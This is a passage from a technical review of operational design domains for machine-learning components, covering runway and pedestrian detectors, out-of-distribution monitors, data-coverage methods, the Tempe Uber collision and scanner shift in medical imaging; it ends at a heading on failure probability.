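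With the detector on, SMIRK missed pedestrians in 2,762 more images, all within 50 m. The road worker appears in 2,546 of these, or 92%. All three pedestrian figures used in verification went through the same scenarios, so about 29,000 of the images within 50 m show the road worker. SMIRK therefore missed him in roughly 9% of them, above the 7% limit, although its average for all pedestrians was well below it. Borg and colleagues reported a separate check of this limit for children, which SMIRK met with 0.81%, but not for the road worker.

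The woman in business clothes was also absent from the training data, yet the detector added only 13 misses for her, and 203 for the child. The detector therefore did not always reject figures that were new to the model. The road worker's clothing may have looked least like that of the three training figures, but the study did not test this explanation.

Two of SMIRK's requirements conflict for the road worker. The system must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios, and it must reject "false positive input that does not resemble the training data". The road worker is in the ODD, so the first requirement covers him, but the detector can only measure his resemblance to the training data. The developers could train both networks on images of road workers, but they would then need a different road worker for verification, and the simulator's catalogue had only one.

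There is a reasonable argument for accepting more missed pedestrians to avoid false detections, because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses but has almost no chance to counteract sudden braking for a traffic cone. Whether this trade-off makes driving safer depends on how often the car encounters road workers and how often it encounters cones. The verification data do not show these frequencies, because the developers chose the proportion of images that contain a pedestrian (97%).

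Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, selected from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of parameter values occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 m or 20 m from the car. Four of the scenarios involved the road worker. If SMIRK rejected him at the start of 9% of approaches, it would still pass all four tests about 69% of the time, so these successes provide little evidence about the problem in the image results.

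The simulator adds a further limit, because almost nothing in it varied except moving clouds and what the developers had scripted. This is acceptable for the stated ODD in the simulator, but the developers warn against using SMIRK in a real car. A real rural road in clear daylight would fit much the same written description but would also have fence posts, shadows and worn markings.

### Comparison with aviation

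European aviation guidance describes a domain mainly through parameter ranges, and automotive testers add scenarios. The 202,712 pedestrian images in SMIRK's verification set come from only 1,848 scenarios, about 110 images each, so counting images would overstate their variety, as it does with repeated pictures of one runway. A scenario can also describe a change over time, such as a pedestrian who stops halfway across. A team can find gaps in parameter ranges with a box count, but a list of scenarios may lack one that nobody imagined. The two methods can be combined, as Borg and colleagues did when they built their scenarios from ranges of speed, distance and angle.

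The industries also differ in where they record a gap in the data. In the takeoff example of Kaakai and colleagues, the developers recorded a gap by narrowing the model's ODD but not the constituent's. SMIRK's published ODD covers the braking feature as a whole. If its developers had written a second ODD for the network, they could have excluded road workers from it until they had training images, which would have made the gap visible in the specification.

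In practice, SMIRK already had a narrower domain for its network. When Borg and colleagues analysed errors, they treated children more than 80 m away as outside the ODD. Their summary of the ODD gives no maximum distance, and the 80 m limit comes from the performance requirements. The limit affects the results because 4,035 of the 4,329 missed images of children were beyond it.

ISO/PAS 8800 brings automotive practice closer to aviation, since developers must now report any part of the input space in which the AI system fails its requirements. The vehicle also needs a way to handle those inputs, which is harder with a camera than with an altimeter. An aircraft can use its altitude reading to pass a takeoff from below sea level to another function before the model receives the input, but a car would first have to recognise road workers in the image. Its makers could instead use a different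 sensor that responds to any person or obstacle, or exclude roadworks from the ODD and rely on map data or warning signs to detect them.

Car makers have an advantage in measuring exposure because large fleets are already on the road. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, put Tesla's supervised driving data at more than 9 billion miles by early 2026. That much data can show how often drivers meet low sun, roadworks or children near the road. The maker of a new aircraft function may have few such records before approval. But car companies do not train on an even sample of those miles. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which engineers find cases that the model got wrong, correct their labels and train the model again. As a result, the training set does not show how often drivers meet each condition.

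## What goes wrong when the training data define the domain

A team with a large data set but no careful description of operating conditions may be tempted to let the system operate wherever its inputs resemble its training data. Tests support claims only about the kinds of input they contain, so this rule appears to keep the system where its test results apply. Engineers can also automate the rule with an OOD detector, which scores how unusual each input is and rejects any that score above a cut-off.

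Hodge and colleagues, who rely on such detectors to notice when a system leaves its ODD, also drew a diagram that helps explain why the shortcut fails. The outermost region is everything the system could meet in the world. Inside it is the ODD, and inside the ODD is M, the part the model has learned from its data. M has holes where the model fails because of its structure or training. A rare traffic sign with few training images can be inside the ODD but outside M. A car that treated the edge of M as its limit would disengage at this sign, although its makers had said the car could handle it. It would also keep driving in the holes. If a car is meant to drive anywhere, its ODD is the whole world, but M is still limited to what the model has learned from its data.

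Because M lies wholly inside the ODD, the diagram cannot show training data from outside the domain. Real data sets often contain such data. In LARD, 36% of the training images fell outside the landing domain. Developers include some out-of-domain data on purpose, such as photographs taken just after sunset. If the training data defined the domain, crews could use the detector after sunset, even though nobody had assessed the hazards of that use.

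### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues ran three kinds of monitor on the same runway detector, so their results show how far a check on the domain agrees with a check on the data. The domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the six permitted ranges. The distribution monitor measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. The third monitor checks values inside the network, just before its output, and rejects an image if they fall outside the ranges recorded for correct detections in training.

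The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in the training data. Dario and colleagues counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box. Their figures give these rates:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Domain | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
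| Distribution | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Model's internal values | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

The domain and distribution monitors rejected similar numbers of images, but mostly different ones. At least one monitor rejected 34.9% of the images, and both rejected about 4.7%. Two independent checks with the same rejection rates would both have rejected 3.9%. If the team had used the distribution monitor as its domain check, it would have accepted about 77% of the landings outside the permitted ranges and rejected about 18% of those inside. Dario and colleagues chose a simple distribution monitor to illustrate the principle. A more sensitive one might detect a steep bank from the tilt of the horizon, but it would still reject permitted landings that were rare in the training data.

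Neither of these monitors was much better than random rejection at finding the detector's errors. This is not a defect in the domain monitor, because a forbidden landing is still forbidden when the detector draws the right box. Dario and colleagues nevertheless count every rejected image with a correct box as lost availability, although all such images rejected by the domain monitor show landings for which the system was never meant to be available.

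A second experiment used test images altered with five kinds of corruption at three strengths. The domain monitor had no weather data, so it missed the fog, which the operational domain excluded. The distribution monitor rejected 95% of images with heavy fog, which was the right response even though the runway detector still worked on 71% of them. In light fog it rejected only 40%, so a crew relying on it would usually have continued in forbidden conditions.

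By contrast, a medium-strength blur like that of frosted glass nearly doubled the detector's error rate, from 20% to 39%, but the distribution monitor rejected 19.4% of the blurred images, almost the same share as of the originals. The blur did not make the four measured properties look unusual.

### Inputs that look familiar after conditions have changed

A better detector would probably have noticed the blur, but other changes don't alter the input. Hodge and colleagues describe concept shift, in which the distribution of inputs stays the same but the correct labels change. They also mention new drone legislation as a change that can occur after deployment. If a law closes an area to drones, the ground below looks the same as before, so a camera-based check would let the flight continue.

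A detector that uses a model's internal features can miss even a visible change, because training does not reward a model for representing differences that do not help with its task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A standard detector based on distances between features scored 0.537, because the network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs. Similarly, a network trained to find runways may not represent the difference between daylight and floodlight if the runway is equally visible in both.

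Detectors that model the data directly avoid this problem but have others. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested eight methods on EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). They altered the recordings in ways that could happen in a clinic, such as filtering out high frequencies or mixing up the electrodes. One method estimated the probability density of each recording and treated a low density as suspicious. After strong filtering, it rated the altered recording as more normal than an unaltered one in about 98% of comparisons (a score of 0.016). The best method scored 0.990 on the same alteration but only 0.604 when a mild filter removed a little of the low-frequency signal.

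*Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) found a similar gap in models that process computer code. One kind of change in the code substantially reduced performance, but every detector tested on the classification tasks scored below 0.59.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

People who adopt the shortcut often care less about resemblance itself than about errors, and assume that a model is right on familiar inputs and wrong on others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested this assumption. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

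D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A model's scope, the set of inputs on which its output is correct, can include inputs outside the in-distribution region and exclude some inside it. One image classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images, 80.4% of slightly brightened ones and 37.9% of strongly brightened ones. A detector that rejected every slightly brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. The classifier also got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, so even an exact match with the training data does not guarantee a correct output.

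Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known source of each image. They combined 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network designs. In the 18 tests with new kinds of object, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It missed the rest because they occurred on familiar images. The results were worse for changes in appearance and for images deliberately altered to fool the network.

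The share of errors that an OOD detector catches also depends on how many unfamiliar images the tester includes. Suppose a classifier errs on 6.3% of familiar images and on every image of a new kind of object. If half the images show new objects, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 1% of the images show new objects, it catches about 14%, because most errors occur on familiar images. A detector with excellent test results may therefore catch few of the errors in a service where new objects are rare.

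Bomatter and Gouk tested the two kinds of check separately and together on a classifier that labelled short EEG segments as normal or abnormal. The classifier was right on 80.5% of ordinary segments. When they added an equal number of segments recorded, in effect, at twice the expected sampling rate, accuracy fell to 67.5%, which implies about 54.5% on the altered segments. Rejecting unfamiliar segments raised accuracy on the mixture to 80.7% but added only 0.3 percentage points on ordinary segments. Rejecting segments on which the classifier had low confidence raised accuracy to 83.8% on ordinary segments but only to 69.3% on the mixture. Using both checks gave 84.1% accuracy on both the ordinary segments and the mixture.

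These results support using an OOD detector as an additional safeguard, but not to decide which inputs belong to the domain. If the makers had stated that the classifier supports machines with the higher sampling rate, the rejected segments would still be permitted inputs. The same applies to rare conditions. Bomatter and Gouk found lower accuracy among the 1% of ordinary segments that their best detector rated most unusual, which they think were rare in training. Rejecting such inputs may be prudent for now, but if the makers also remove them from the domain, low accuracy on them no longer counts as a shortfall to fix.

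### A limit that moves and that nobody can read

Guérin and colleagues note that replacing one network with another would probably change both the model's scope and the ideal monitor. The limits that OOD detectors set can also change with retraining, even on the same data. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 versions of an image classifier that had the same architecture and training images but different training methods. They tested 21 detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar images. On average, detection improved as the classifier's accuracy rose to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and then declined slightly as accuracy rose further. No detector was best for every version. The study measured how well the detectors' scores separated familiar from unfamiliar images, and this separation can change only if some images' scores change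 relative to others. A team that retrains only to gain accuracy may therefore change which inputs its system accepts.

New data can move the limit further. Suppose the runway company rejects any image darker than 99% of its training set. If it adds 5,000 photographs taken at dusk to the original 100,000, the darkest 1% will all be dusk photographs, and the detector will start to accept landings at dusk without anyone having to decide to permit them. With a written domain, the company would have to change the words "sun above the horizon", and a reviewer could ask for evidence to support the change.

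A pilot preparing for a January flight to Oslo can look up the time of sunset and the forecast visibility, but not the entropy of an image the camera hasn't taken yet. Limits on values inside the network are even harder to use, and Dario and colleagues call such rules opaque and uninformative for system safety. A crew can obey a warning light during the approach, but by then it is too late to choose a different departure time or load extra fuel to divert to another airport. An operator also needs limits in advance to train crews and write procedures.

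### A domain computed from records

Christensen and colleagues deliberately derive a domain from data, but they use named parameters such as altitude and speed instead of pixels. They argue that experts can state the range of each parameter but often miss the dependencies between parameters, especially in complex environments or for older systems without a full description. Records of actual operation contain those dependencies whether or not anyone has noticed them. Their method has six steps:

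1. Engineers label each record as inside or explicitly outside the domain. They set some of the inside records apart for calibration and remove duplicates from the rest, which become anchor points.
2. A program places a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, on each anchor point xᵢ: αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)). Its value is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σᵢ sets the width of the kernel along each parameter.
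3. The program calculates each width from the distance to the nearest other anchor. Anchors in dense areas get wide kernels, and isolated anchors get narrow ones.
4. It combines the kernels into one score, α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)). If two anchors each contribute 0.6 and the others nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84.
5. It checks the score at every record labelled as outside. If a score is above a chosen limit, the program narrows the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeats this until all such scores are within the limit.
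6. It scores the calibration records and sets a cut-off for membership. With 999 calibration records and a 10% limit on wrongly excluded records, the cut-off is the 100th lowest score.

Rarity affects the computed domain through the kernel widths as well as the cut-off. For example, with one parameter and 1,000 anchors, an anchor whose nearest neighbour is at the median distance gets a kernel about 1.6 times that distance wide (one standard deviation). If the nearest neighbour is five times as far away, the kernel is only about 0.2 times the median distance wide. If the runway company had a single record of a landing with low sun and snow, the computed domain would include little beyond that exact combination of values. Christensen and colleagues regard this as suitably conservative where data are sparse, although it can also exclude almost all of a condition that is permitted but rare.

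#### Validation

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains with known boundaries, comparing it with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the anchors. For a domain made of two separate discs, the area shared by the computed and true domains was 86% of the area they covered together, compared with 49% for the convex hull. For a ring, the two methods did about equally well. A domain with five parameters was much harder. At a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the method wrongly included 86% of the test points outside the true domain, so its accuracy depends heavily on the cut-off chosen in the last step.

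They then applied it to two experimental networks for aircraft collision avoidance, one for vertical manoeuvres (622,110 anchors) and one for horizontal manoeuvres (385,925 anchors). For each network they generated a million test points, half spread evenly over slightly widened parameter ranges and half close to recorded points. More than 99% of the test points inside the computed domains were also inside the known domains. But at the calibrated cut-off, the computed domains included only 59% of the test points inside the known domain for the vertical network and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the known domains.

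The calibration was meant to exclude at most 10% of new records, but the domain computed for the vertical network excluded 41% of the permitted test points. Both figures can be correct, because the 10% limit weights conditions by how often they occur in the records, while the test points also covered permitted conditions missing from the records. An operator who saw only the 10% figure could greatly overestimate how much of the intended domain the system covers.

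The tests also don't show that the program finds dependencies experts have missed, which is the main argument for the method. In each test, Christensen and colleagues treated a human-specified domain as the correct answer, so any disagreement counted as an error in the computed domain. Such a test can measure how well the program recovers a known boundary. To show that it finds missed dependencies, someone would have to find a disagreement in which further investigation proved the experts wrong.

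#### Points outside the domain

Christensen and colleagues tested how the method treats forbidden conditions by declaring one region of the vertical network's domain to be outside it. The region covered encounters with a height difference of at most 300 feet and at most 8 seconds until the aircraft were closest, and it held 62,192 of the records, or 10%. They built the domain from 20,000 records outside the region and used the records inside it as examples of what to exclude. The program needed 4,389 adjustments, which changed 235 kernels.

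The convex hull wrongly admitted 55% of new points from the forbidden region. The kernel method admitted 4.2% without the examples and 0.55% with them. The examples improved the result, but people had written the rule about height and time that defined the exclusion. If they had treated the 62,192 records as ordinary operation, the program would have included the region in the domain. The adjustment also constrains the score only at the recorded outside points. Christensen and colleagues warn that it cannot guarantee that a dangerous region with no records will be excluded, and say it should complement exclusions specified by experts.

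#### What happened and what is permitted

Operational records show what happened, which may be neither intended nor safe. If some crews landed with 4 km of visibility despite a 5 km minimum, a domain computed from all their flights would permit 4 km. If the airline had never flown to an airport with snow, the domain would exclude snow, even if the airline had bought the system to fly to such airports. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds the conditions that the records cover well, and that somebody has to establish separately whether those conditions are safe. They have not tested the method on mislabelled records or on operations that change after development.

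The computed domain is more useful as a check on a written one. If the written domain is larger, the company can collect more data, justify the extrapolation or narrow the conditions, as the developers of the takeoff model did below sea level. If the computed domain is larger, someone has to find out whether the written rule is too strict or crews have been breaking it. For the landings at 4 km, the engineers would need to ask the crews and examine the hazards, because they cannot tell from the flight records alone which is true.

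## What goes wrong when the stated domain is taken as proof about the data

The opposite shortcut is to assume that the training data cover every condition the written domain permits. For example, a crew confirms that it is daylight and that visibility is at least 5 km, and concludes that the runway detector was trained on similar conditions. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, come close to making this true by definition. They write that a learned function is safe to use when conditions in operation match those in the training data, and that these conditions "are formally defined" as the ODD. On that definition, the data would include every permitted condition. But engineers usually write an ODD as a list of ranges, and must check separately whether the data match it.

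### What a few parameters leave out

An aircraft's position, its attitude and the weather determine only a small part of what its camera records. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) kept these conditions the same and changed the source of the images. They described each landing in a file that gave the aircraft's position and attitude, the runway, the date and the time. Five programs drew the scene: three virtual globes based on satellite pictures (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). Apart from small shifts in runway position, all five versions of a landing satisfy the same written domain.

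A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on those from the other four programs. A detector trained on all five had the best average result. Two simulators may differ more than two real cameras do, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real aircraft. But the experiment shows that a landing can meet every stated limit on position, attitude and weather and still produce an image the detector cannot handle.

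### Counting cells

The team could add parameters so that the description captures more of the image, and then check for data in every combination, as in EASA's box count. Ten parameters with five bins each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, and 100,000 images could cover at most about 1% of them. An eleventh parameter would raise the total to about 49 million. Checking only pairs of parameters is far easier. The 45 pairs have 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in all, and a few dozen well-chosen images could cover them. Those images would still leave almost all of the 9.8 million full combinations empty.

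Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, make the full count more manageable by removing cells first. Engineers group similar parameters, work out how the remaining ones depend on each other, exclude combinations that are impossible or not critical, and then divide what is left into bins. A cell counts as covered if it contains at least one data point, and the data are complete only if every remaining cell is covered.

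The researchers tried the method on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five inputs are the height difference, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are closest and the previous advice.

| Stage | Cells |
|---|---|
| All five inputs (100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9) | 55,296,000 |
| One bin each for the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice | 192,000 |
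| Encounters judged non-critical removed | 76,416 |
| Remaining cells with at least one data point | 2,001 (2.62%) |

One of the exclusions depends on how quickly the aircraft can close the height difference. With τ seconds left, a conflict is possible only if the difference in feet is at most

h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200τ/60)

With 10 seconds left, the limit is about 633 feet, so the method removes a cell with a difference of 1,000 feet.

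The data set had 1.97 million rows, but they occupied only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells. The rows came from earlier simulations not designed for coverage, so the low figure doesn't count against the method. The program also lists the empty cells, which engineers can turn into new test scenarios.

Full coverage would prove that the data include at least one encounter in each remaining cell. Stefani and colleagues call this "necessary but not sufficient" for safety, because it does not show that the model behaves correctly there. If the network gives bad advice in a tenth of the encounters in a cell, a single test in that cell will miss the problem 90% of the time. Coverage also does not show how often encounters in each cell occur in service, or whether the network's internal representation separates inputs that require different advice. The researchers have not yet demonstrated the method on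 a domain with many parameters.

Two of the reductions also need more justification. The first removes 99.7% of the cells by treating two inputs as constant. The other aircraft flies level in all the scenarios considered, so full coverage would provide no evidence about encounters with a climbing aircraft. The second excludes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart, for example when the pilot's own aircraft is 200 feet below the other and descending. Such an encounter is harmless only if the descent continues. A faulty network might issue a climb advisory, and engineers would need to test that cell to detect the fault.

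Cell counts are more informative for VerticalCAS than for a camera. Each VerticalCAS cell spans 30 feet of height difference, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second, so encounters in the same cell are similar in those respects. A camera cell for "low sun, visibility from 5 to 10 km" includes runways in deserts, cities and snowfields, so images in the same cell can look very different.

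Engineers have to check frequencies separately. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, the same group finds the chi-square test unsuitable for large data sets and uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead:

D = Σ P log(P/Q)

P is a bin's target share and Q is its share in the data. The paper rates values of D below 0.05 as excellent and those from 0.05 to 0.15 as good. These ratings can hide a shortage of a rare condition. If the target for low sun is 1% and the data contain 0.1%, D is about 0.014, which is rated excellent. If the data contain no low sun at all, the method assigns the empty bin a share of one in a million, and D is about 0.08, which is still rated good. The group's completeness check would detect the empty bin but not the tenfold shortage.

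### The model's own domain

For ordinary equipment, a written domain is often enough. Engineers design a component for a range of temperatures, and a simple sensor shows when the temperature is outside that range. In a 2024 position paper, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that learned components are different. People describe the domain in terms of weather, road layouts and other road users, but a neural network processes arrays of numbers, so its actual domain differs from the written one. In their example, an object detector labels street art on a building as a bus, and few people would think to mention street art when writing a domain for city driving.

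The conditions that people find difficult are not always the hardest for a model. The runway detector that Dario and colleagues tested performed better in heavy fog than under a moderate frosted-glass blur. A model can also work outside its written limits. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector to find a runway only when the aircraft was within the permitted approach limits for it. The detector still found 4,632 (57%) of the 8,178 test runways for which the aircraft was slightly outside those limits.

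Ryan and McDermid propose using the written domain to design the model, then examining the trained model to find its actual domain. Safety engineers would analyse the gaps between the two and look for ways to handle them elsewhere in the system. They would retrain the model only if a gap was dangerous enough and they had no better remedy. In service, monitors would look for conditions the model handles poorly, rather than conditions a person would find difficult. Ryan and McDermid warn that refining the written domain and adding training data may close only a few more gaps, at a disproportionate cost, and create false confidence.

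The paper leaves open how feasible it is to interrogate a model to find its actual domain. Someone has to translate the model's internal representation into terms that safety engineers can use, and each retraining may change the actual domain and require a new safety analysis. Interrogation also needs inputs, and engineers would find the mural problem only if they thought of murals or a program happened to generate one. They would end up with a list of known failures rather than a complete boundary. Even complete knowledge of what the model gets right would not determine where operators may use it. The proposal is more convincing as an addition to the written domain than as a replacement, and the paper has no experiment showing that interrogation is a better use of effort than collecting more data.

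### The Tempe collision

Ryan and McDermid attribute a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, to a learned system's lack of understanding of its domain. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a more complicated account in its investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

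The Uber test car in Tempe was within its stated operating conditions. Uber allowed automated driving there only on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph, and not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. It set no limits on lighting. The car was on a mapped route, on a dry road with street lighting, at about 45 mph. Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, but that count does not show how many people pushing bicycles appeared in the training data. None of the stated limits concerned how pedestrians might behave.

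Several design decisions affected how the system responded to her. By default, it did not predict that pedestrians away from a crosswalk would cross the road, although it could predict a crossing from someone's movement if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian. When the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It treated objects in the "other" class as stationary.

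The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
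| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, when the car was about 107 m away. The system limited braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could build up to 5 m/s³. Even with those limits, a car at 44 mph needs only about 41 m to stop (25 m while the braking builds up and 16 m at full strength). More training images might have improved the classification, but they would not have changed the rule that discarded her earlier positions, which Uber changed after the crash.

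When the system detected the emergency, it was designed to suppress braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. By then it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and it was not designed to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It did not name any of these technical failures as the probable cause. Its contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and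 insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

The crash is therefore evidence that a system can fail badly while every stated condition holds, but poor evidence that a gap in the training data causes deaths. Uber could have foreseen the situation, since its operators occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks and its operator training covered such crossings.

### Measured losses inside the stated conditions

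Comparative tests give stronger evidence about unfamiliar data, because researchers can change what the model has seen while keeping the stated conditions much the same. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) does this with NAVSIM, a set of recorded drives in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. In the standard version, 89.6% of the test scenes are within 4 m of a training scene. The researchers made a new version in which training and test scenes come from different parts of the same four cities. They then compared models trained on each version, using 7,941 scenes that neither had seen in training. Each model received a score out of 100, which falls if the planned path leaves the road, comes too close to other objects or makes little progress.

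| Model | Standard training set | Separated by place | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and laser scanner) | 87.45 | 81.39 | −6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser (cameras) | 81.02 | 77.19 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.16 | 89.72 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no view of the road) | 64.34 | 62.82 | −1.5 |

Ego-MLP cannot recognise a place, so its loss suggests how much of the change comes from other differences between the training sets. Most of the rest seems to come from memorising places. DiffusionDrive's two versions differed by 6.9 points where a drive in the standard training set had passed the same spot, but by only 0.7 elsewhere. The models trained on the standard set could also predict roads outside the cameras' view. An average loss of a few points can hide serious failures. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%.

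The standard test uses streets from the training data, and whether it exaggerates performance depends on the stated domain. If the domain is a fixed set of mapped streets, as in Tempe, the test resembles actual operation, and having memorized those streets may help the model until the layout changes. If the domain is "urban roads in these four cities", the test overstates how well the model performs on permitted streets that were not in its training data.

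Researchers disagree about how much memory of places affects driving performance. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and found no drop in its score on a benchmark that includes artificially redrawn scenes. They concluded that remembering places was unlikely to explain driving performance. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser, and both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh but less than one point in the other cities. The two experiments used different models and scenes, so both results can be correct. Nobody has settled whether the effect persists in redrawn scenes.

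Current runway studies test at airports left out of training, but do not measure how much performance drops there. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) uses real images from 95 airports for training and 10 others for testing. Bougacha and colleagues split 260 airports roughly evenly between training and testing. Their detector scored 0.967 out of 1 at the unseen airports when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by only 50%, and 0.812 when the required overlap was 75%. These are good results for new places, but the drop cannot be calculated without a comparison at familiar airports.

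#### New scanners

In medicine, a stated domain might specify a type of scan and a group of patients but not the scanner. A model can then learn to use differences between scanners as a shortcut. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) examines this risk by testing whether a program can identify the scanner from the features a model uses. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports evidence that models for blood-cell images rely on such differences. When the researchers removed the features most closely associated with the scanner and retrained the classifier, scores on other scanners rose by 0.13 to 0.15 for three general-purpose image models and by at most 0.05 for a specialised blood-cell model.

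The loss also depends on the method. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) found that most methods that use errors in a reconstructed image did significantly worse on scans from different scanners when patients had large lesions. Methods that compare learned features were largely unaffected. Lesion size affected performance more than the scanner did.

Some models transfer well across scanners. *Shape Over Intensity* (2026) describes a brain aneurysm detector that analyses shape. It achieved an average AUROC of 0.927 on scanner makes left out of training, compared with 0.896 to 0.953 when training and test scans came from the same make. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) reports a test that isolated the effect of the scanner by scanning the same tissue slides on three devices. Most slides received the same grade on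 all three.

The makers of a medical model therefore cannot assume that a new scanner is harmless or that it will ruin performance. They have to test the model on scanners left out of training entirely. If performance drops, training on more varied scanners may help more than training on more images. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) found that a training method designed to reduce scanner effects worked better as the number of scanner types rose to five, while adding a similar scanner helped little. Hospitals can also adjust for a new scanner without labelled examples, but the adjustments in the liver study need a batch of scans from that scanner first, so they cannot help with the first patient.

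### Flight tests at the German Aerospace Center

A monitor that checks stated conditions is still useful, as flight tests at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) show. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that looks for people on an air taxi's landing pad. They used a drone with a downward-facing camera, and mannequins in place of people. The drone's operational domain allowed altitudes up to 100 m, speeds up to 15 m/s and camera angles up to 45° either way. The detector's ODD was narrower, with altitudes from 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and angles within 10°.

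The team recorded 6,993 images on 12 flights and labelled 587 of them, chosen at random. Across all the labelled images, 74% of the detections were correct, and the detector found 51% of the mannequins. Within the ODD, these figures rose to 96% and 87%. The monitor therefore removed many images on which the detector did badly. But the detector still missed about one mannequin in eight under permitted conditions, which is a high rate for a system meant to stop an aircraft from landing on someone.

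The tests also do not show that the limits are in the right place. The flights outside the ODD were mostly far outside it, at 80 m or 10 m altitude, at 15 m/s, or with the camera tilted by 45°. No flights were planned at 55 m or 12 m/s, so the detector might work just as well slightly beyond the limits. All the flights took place at one airfield during one week in October, which leaves other backgrounds and seasons untested.

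On the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the images. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so it met the limits on altitude, speed and angle. Brightness, colour saturation and entropy were similar to those on flights without tape. The problem showed only in the measure of edges, which never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it.

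An edge check would have caught this fault but may not catch every kind of blur. The distribution monitor of Dario and colleagues also measured edges, and it mostly missed the frosted-glass blur.

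## Estimating failure rates in service from a domain, an exposure model and test data

The runway company can keep its written domain, exposure model and test results separate, and combine them only when it calculates a failure rate. In its assurance case, or safety case, the domain D determines which landings the claim covers. The exposure model gives the share of those landings on which each condition occurs, and the tests give the miss rate in each condition. If an airline changes its timetable, the company updates the exposure model and recalculates the failure rate from its existing test results.

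### The failure probability

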